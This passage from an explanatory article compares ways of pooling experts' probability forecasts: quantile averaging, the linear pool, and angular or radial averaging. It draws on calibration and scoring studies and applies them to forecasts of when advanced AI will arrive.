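Averaging quantiles preserves the experts' overconfidence, because the averaged interval is as wide as the experts' intervals are on average. Cooke examined 49 studies carried out since 2006, on subjects such as ice sheets and volcanic eruptions. The studies asked 530 experts about 580 quantities from their own fields whose true values were known to the analysts. For each study, Cooke tested whether the true values fell between each expert's stated quantiles as often as they should. Only 26% of the experts passed at the 5% significance level.

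| | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the test rejects calibration at the 5% level | 28 | 2 |
| Studies in which it does so at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 |
| Average informativeness | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| Average of accuracy × informativeness | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A perfectly calibrated method would fail about two or three of 49 tests at the 5% level, so the linear pool did about as well as one could hope. The quantile average failed in more than half of the studies. In its worst case, a study on oil, a calibrated method would have had about a 2 in 10 billion chance of scoring at least as badly as the quantile average, and an 88% chance of scoring at least as badly as the linear pool. Neither the number of experts nor the number of questions helped much to predict where quantile averaging would fail.

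The verdict is less clear in the last two rows, where the quantile average was twice as informative as the linear pool and almost tied with it on the combined score. Informativeness measures how concentrated a forecast is, and Cooke's combined score multiplies it by statistical accuracy (the probability from the test). A pool that weighted experts by their performance on the known quantities had a much higher combined score, averaging 0.55. But Cooke calculated those weights from the same answers used to score the pool, and timeline experts have no comparable set of answers about distant AI milestones.

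Quantile averaging also did worse on central estimates. The geometric mean error was 63% of the true value for averaged medians and 43% for the linear pool's median. The arithmetic mean errors were 1,472 and 3.8 times the true value, because some experts missed by orders of magnitude. A few such answers can move an averaged median a long way but hardly affect the median of a linear pool.

A forecast can fail a calibration test without getting a worse score. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, objects to proper scores partly for this reason. If someone gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses, their total score is the same whether 100 or 50 of the tosses land heads. A calibration test would reject the forecast after 100 heads, but the score would show the problem only when compared with the score of someone who had noticed that the coin was biased.

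Cooke's objection to the interval score, where lower is better, uses a quantity equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A correct central 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, a correct 80% interval 0.90, and a correct 2% interval 0.51, so an expert who could choose the level would choose a narrow interval. An expert who falsely claimed 40% confidence in the single point 0.5 would score 0.83, better than the correct 90% interval. Cooke acknowledges that fixing the level prevents this, because claiming 90% confidence in that point gives a score of 5. Timeline surveys fix the levels, so this objection doesn't affect the comparison between a pooled interval and the experts' intervals.

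The objection to the CRPS is more relevant. With the same quantity, a forecast spread evenly from 0 to 0.7 and one spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, although the first rules out 30% of the actual outcomes and the second rules out 60%. The best reply is that the correct forecast still has the best expected score, 0.167 by Cooke's own formula. But among wrong forecasts, the CRPS lets concentration compensate for overconfidence, so a quantile average can score well and still fail a calibration test. Someone who plans to use the 10% year as a real one-in-ten risk should check both the score and the calibration.

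### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng's method, angular averaging, averages the experts' CDFs along parallel lines that slope down to the right. Each line crosses every expert's curve, and averaging the years and the probabilities of the crossing points gives one point on the pooled curve. An angle of 0° (horizontal lines) gives quantile averaging, and 90° (vertical lines) gives the linear pool.

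This is easy to work out for the experts who are certain of 2030 and 2050. Suppose each line falls 5 percentage points a year, which is a 45° line if the graph is square and runs from 2030 to 2050. A line that crosses the first expert's curve at 60% in 2030 reaches the second expert's curve at 0% in 2042. The average of the two points is 2036 and 30%. Repeating this for other parallel lines gives a pooled forecast spread evenly from 2030 to 2050. If AI arrives in 2027, this forecast scores 9.7, between the linear pool's 8 and the quantile average's 13. If it arrives in 2040, the forecast scores 1.7, between the quantile average's 0 and the linear pool's 5.

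Taylor and Meng prove that angular averaging scores no worse than the average expert under the CRPS, whatever the angle. It gives the same mean as the other two methods and a lower variance than the linear pool. But the meaning of an angle depends on how many years the analyst shows on the horizontal axis. Stretching the axis to include a respondent who names the year 3000 would make a 45° line almost horizontal relative to everyone else's distributions, so the result would be close to quantile averaging.

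Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, let the angle change along the curve. Their lines fan out from one or more fixed points, so they call the method radial averaging. With two points, it can average horizontally in the tails and vertically in the middle, or the reverse. They developed it because, on Covid forecasts, horizontal averaging did better in some parts of the curve and vertical averaging did better in others. With suitable points, the pooled forecast can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool. An analyst needs past outcomes to choose the points well.

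### Which method has done better in practice?

Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Respondents give a probability for each of several ranges, and analysts turn these probabilities into CDFs. The quantile average did better whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident.

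Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and added European forecasts, US Covid deaths and electricity prices. The US survey had a median of 32 forecasters for growth and 34 for inflation. The Covid data covered the whole country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, with forecasts from 74 weeks used for the test. In this table, lower scores are better and only scores in the same row are comparable:

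| Forecasts | Quantile average | Linear pool | Angular average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 38.1 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| US inflation | 35.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| European growth | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| European inflation | 67.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| European unemployment | 23.2 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| Covid deaths, whole US | 897.3 | 949.1 | 903.3 |
| Covid deaths, all 52 series | 55.5 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Electricity prices, three models | 181.1 | 178.9 | 177.7 |

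(The Covid scores are averages of doubled pinball losses at 23 levels, and the others are CRPS values.)

The advantage that Lichtendahl and colleagues found for quantile averaging holds only for US inflation. The methods are nearly tied on growth, and the linear pool scores better on all three European series. On Covid deaths, quantile averaging did 5.5% better for the whole country but 5% worse on average across the 52 series. Most of the other differences are under 3%, far smaller than the gap between the methods in Cooke's calibration tests.

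Angular averaging had the best score in four of the eight rows and tied for best in two others, but its gains over the better of the two older methods were small. The best angle varied by subject. It was around 75° for US growth and 90° for European growth, and among the states it stayed near 0° for Florida and near 90° for Texas. Forecasters therefore can't borrow an angle from another field for AI timelines.

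When no outcomes are available to test the methods, *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing between them based on why the forecasts differ. Differences between noisy estimates of the same distribution are like sampling error, which the average should remove, as quantile averaging does. If the forecasts rest on rival hypotheses, their differences are real uncertainty, and averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) keeps it.

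They illustrated this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models predicted the total number of cases in a year, and two of them assumed that immunity fades. If immunity did not fade, the total could not exceed 1,000. If it did, the disease either died out after one wave or persisted and caused 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Quantile averaging produced a forecast with a peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where no model expected the total to fall. The linear pool had a better CRPS than quantile averaging for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

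The result was different for peak weekly cases, which hardly depend on whether immunity fades. For that outcome, the models differed mainly in how fast they expected the disease to spread. Quantile averaging did better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. The simulation drew its outcomes from the same kinds of model that made the forecasts, so it could not test what happens when every model is wrong in the same way.

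### How much spread is at stake for AI?

Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement and 49% to each person's own uncertainty, which suggests that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles matters a great deal. A linear pool keeps all of this variation, while quantile averaging keeps at most the 49%. The quantile average's standard deviation is therefore at most 70% (√0.49) of the linear pool's. If the same split held for a timeline and both pools were bell curves, a linear pool with an 80% interval of 50 years would correspond to a quantile average with an 80% interval of at most 35 years.

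The right width depends on how correlated the experts' errors are. In the earlier model without bias, disagreement equals σ²(1 − ρ), and the error of a large panel's average has a variance of about ρσ². Setting disagreement to 51% of the linear pool's variance gives the size of the panel's actual errors, measured in standard deviations of the linear pool:

√(0.51 × ρ / (1 − ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Actual error | Stated by the quantile average | Stated by the linear pool |
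|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1 |

The quantile average has about the right width at a correlation of 0.5, and the linear pool at 0.66. Both are too narrow at the 0.80 or more that Diebold and colleagues estimated for economic growth, but the linear pool is closer to the right width. At the 0.39 in Cooke's expert panels, both are too wide and the quantile average is closer. A bias shared by the experts would add to the actual error and strengthen the case for the linear pool.

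The difference is easiest to see in the early years. The quantile average of experts A, B and C gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. For the same date, A gives 50%, B gives 15% (assuming a straight line between B's stated quantiles), and C gives less than 10%. The linear pool therefore gives between 22% and 25%, more than twice as much as the quantile average. The pool reaches 10% between 2028 and 2030, so someone who starts a safeguard when the chance of arrival reaches 10% would start at least a year earlier using the pool than using the quantile average.

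This sensitivity to early forecasts has a drawback. Suppose one expert in ten is certain of 2027 and the other nine are certain of 2050. The linear pool's 10% year is 2027, while the quantile average's is late 2047. With the linear pool, the safeguard's date then depends on one bad forecast if the lone expert is simply overconfident. But if that expert understands something the others have missed, quantile averaging loses most of the warning, because it moves the date only about two years earlier than 2050.

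The linear pool handles extremely late answers much better than quantile averaging does. In a survey of 500, one respondent can change the pooled probability for any year by at most 0.2 percentage points, even by naming a date millions of years away. The pool can also include people who think the capability may never arrive, in which case the pooled curve levels off below 100%.

For AI timelines, the linear pool is the safer choice when experts are overconfident, when their forecasts may all be too late, or when they hold rival theories of progress. An expert who expects AI to speed up its own development may predict 2030, while one who expects slow adoption may predict 2060. Averaging their years gives 2045, which fits neither theory. Quantile averaging suits experts who share a theory and differ mainly in their estimates of its inputs, if their intervals are wide enough and some of their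 forecasts are too early while others are too late. It also suits a survey that collected only a few quantiles, since the linear pool would require the analyst to assume the rest of each expert's distribution.
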